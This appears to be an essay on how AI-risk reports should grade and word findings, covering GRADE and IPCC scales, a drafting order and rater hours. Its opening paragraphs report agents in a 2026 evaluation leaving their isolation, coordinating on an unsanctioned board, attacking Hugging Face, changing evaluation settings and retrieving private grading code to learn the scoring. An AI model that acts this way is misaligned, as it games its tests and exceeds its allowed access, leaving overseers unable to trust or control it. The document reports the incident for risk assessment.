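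In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

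The report had described attempts to evade oversight mainly as something that happened in laboratory demonstrations and usually failed. After July, that description was out of date, and so was the unqualified negative in the February sentence, which relied on it. These incidents don't prove that the sentence was wrong when it appeared, because it rested on evidence from before December 2025. They also weren't a loss of control in the report's sense, since OpenAI evidently regained control.

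Some evidence is still reassuring. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, mainly because of their limited capabilities. The United Nations panel had written in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. If both are right, the models' limited capabilities are the main protection, and misjudging them would matter a great deal.

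| Judgement | February 2026 | December 2026 | Where another rater could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE starting level | High, for results on the tests themselves | High | Refuse to use GRADE, since there is no intervention |
| Risk of bias | One level down, because models can recognise tests | One level down | Two levels down |
| Indirectness | One level down, because many tests used older models working alone | Two levels down, because newer agents have worked together | One level down in both months |
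| GRADE certainty | Low | Very low | Low in both months |
| IPCC evidence | Medium | Limited | Medium in both months |
| IPCC agreement | High, though nobody had surveyed experts | Medium, a guess | Unknown, so no rating |
| IPCC confidence | Medium | Low | Medium in both months |
| Likelihood | None | None | A panel could survey its members |

In December the finding could read:

- GRADE-style: "Current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control (very low certainty)."
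- IPCC-style: the same sentence, with "low confidence".
- Free prose: "As far as is publicly known, no AI system has kept operating against a sustained effort to shut it down. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents in a test broke into another company's systems. Tests can't rule out that the most capable systems could do more, because models sometimes recognise tests and developers don't release every model."

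### What a minister would learn from each version

A minister reading the GRADE-style version can quickly see that AI is not a proven cause of weak youth hiring. But this version leaves out the other possible causes and the disagreement among economists, and it has no place for the forecast about faster progress. Its label could also mislead on the loss-of-control finding. A hurried reader who sees "loss of control" next to "very low" may feel reassured, but the label means that the evidence for reassurance is weak.

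The IPCC-style version covers all three findings and is the only one that describes agreement. Its rating for the finding on faster progress, "limited evidence, low agreement", would stop a minister from treating 20% as an established figure, but it leaves out both numbers.

Only faster progress has a likelihood, even though it has the least evidence of the three findings and millions of payroll records support the employment gap. The number is still useful because an official can compare it with the probability at which a precaution would be justified, but he also needs to see the sentence about the two small groups next to it.

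The free prose gives the reasons, so a minister could ask her officials better questions, such as whether the national survey has newer data. But the prose on young workers is about three times as long as the original sentence, and readers can't use it to compare findings quickly across chapters. It also depends on the writer's honesty, because leaving out the national survey would make the paragraph shorter and more striking, and few readers would notice. A fixed set of judgements makes this omission harder, because the rater has to record whether the sources are consistent.

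### A drafting order

The young-worker finding dropped from moderate to very low certainty when the claim was about the cause of the trend instead of the trend itself. So assessors have to word the claim before they rate it. The other steps also work best in a fixed order.

1. State the outcome, the population and the date. The forecast about faster progress lost its deadline between the survey and the report. Careful organisations make similar mistakes. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after an error in how it presented the framing of a survey question.
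2. Group the evidence by independent source. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published several versions of their study, but all use ADP's records and count as one source. The American Community Survey is another. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute both wrote up the pilot survey, which is still one survey.
3. Have each rater rate alone before any discussion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once respondents had learned the results of a trial and seen each other's forecasts. Because they received both, it is hard to tell how much they learned and how much they conformed.
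4. Record the spread. If three of five raters choose "moderate" and two choose "low", the team should keep those numbers even if it prints one word.
5. Pair words with numbers, and state what each range represents.
6. Give the reasons, starting with the one most likely to change the rating. For youth hiring, that is the adjustment for education, which halves the gap.
7. Set a review date and a trigger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish new figures every month, so a yearly review would suit the employment finding. For loss of control, the trigger could be any case in which agents escape their isolation, which would have reopened the February sentence in July.
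8. Test the text on readers. Ask about ten officials to state in their own words how likely the outcome is, how good the evidence is and how bad the outcome would be. If a third of all officials would misread the sentence, the chance that none of the ten does is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. A misreading that affects only one official in ten would escape the test about 35% of the time.

The team should repeat the last step whenever an editor shortens a finding for the summary. The phrase "such as writing" looks like it came from that kind of shortening.

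### The added work

The hours below are guesses, since the time needed to rate an AI finding will vary greatly with the amount of evidence. The only measurement they are based on is from Murphy and colleagues, whose experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

| Task for one finding | Hours |
|---|---|
| One writer summarises the evidence and the reasons | 3 |
| Three raters work alone for 45 minutes each | 2.25 |
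| The raters and a chair talk for 20 minutes | 1.3 |
| Someone outside the team checks the wording | 0.5 |
| Total | About 7 |

A report with 300 findings would need about 2,100 hours, or 70 hours from each member of a writing team of 30. That is nearly two weeks of full-time work for people who usually have other jobs. The estimate excludes testing on readers and the time chapter authors spend finding and reading the studies. If each summary took three working days instead of three hours, the total would be about 8,400 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work.

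Rating only the headline findings would take much less time. If a three-page summary contains 40 statements that someone might act on, rating them would take about 280 hours, a little over nine hours per team member. Ratings would also be most useful in the summary, since many officials read nothing else.

The team should choose which findings to rate before it knows the ratings, or it may pick the ones that look strong. The list should include improbable outcomes with very large effects. A headline that combines several claims, like the one about employment, needs a separate rating for each claim. The remaining findings could keep their ordinary prose, with a notice that a missing rating doesn't mean the evidence is strong.
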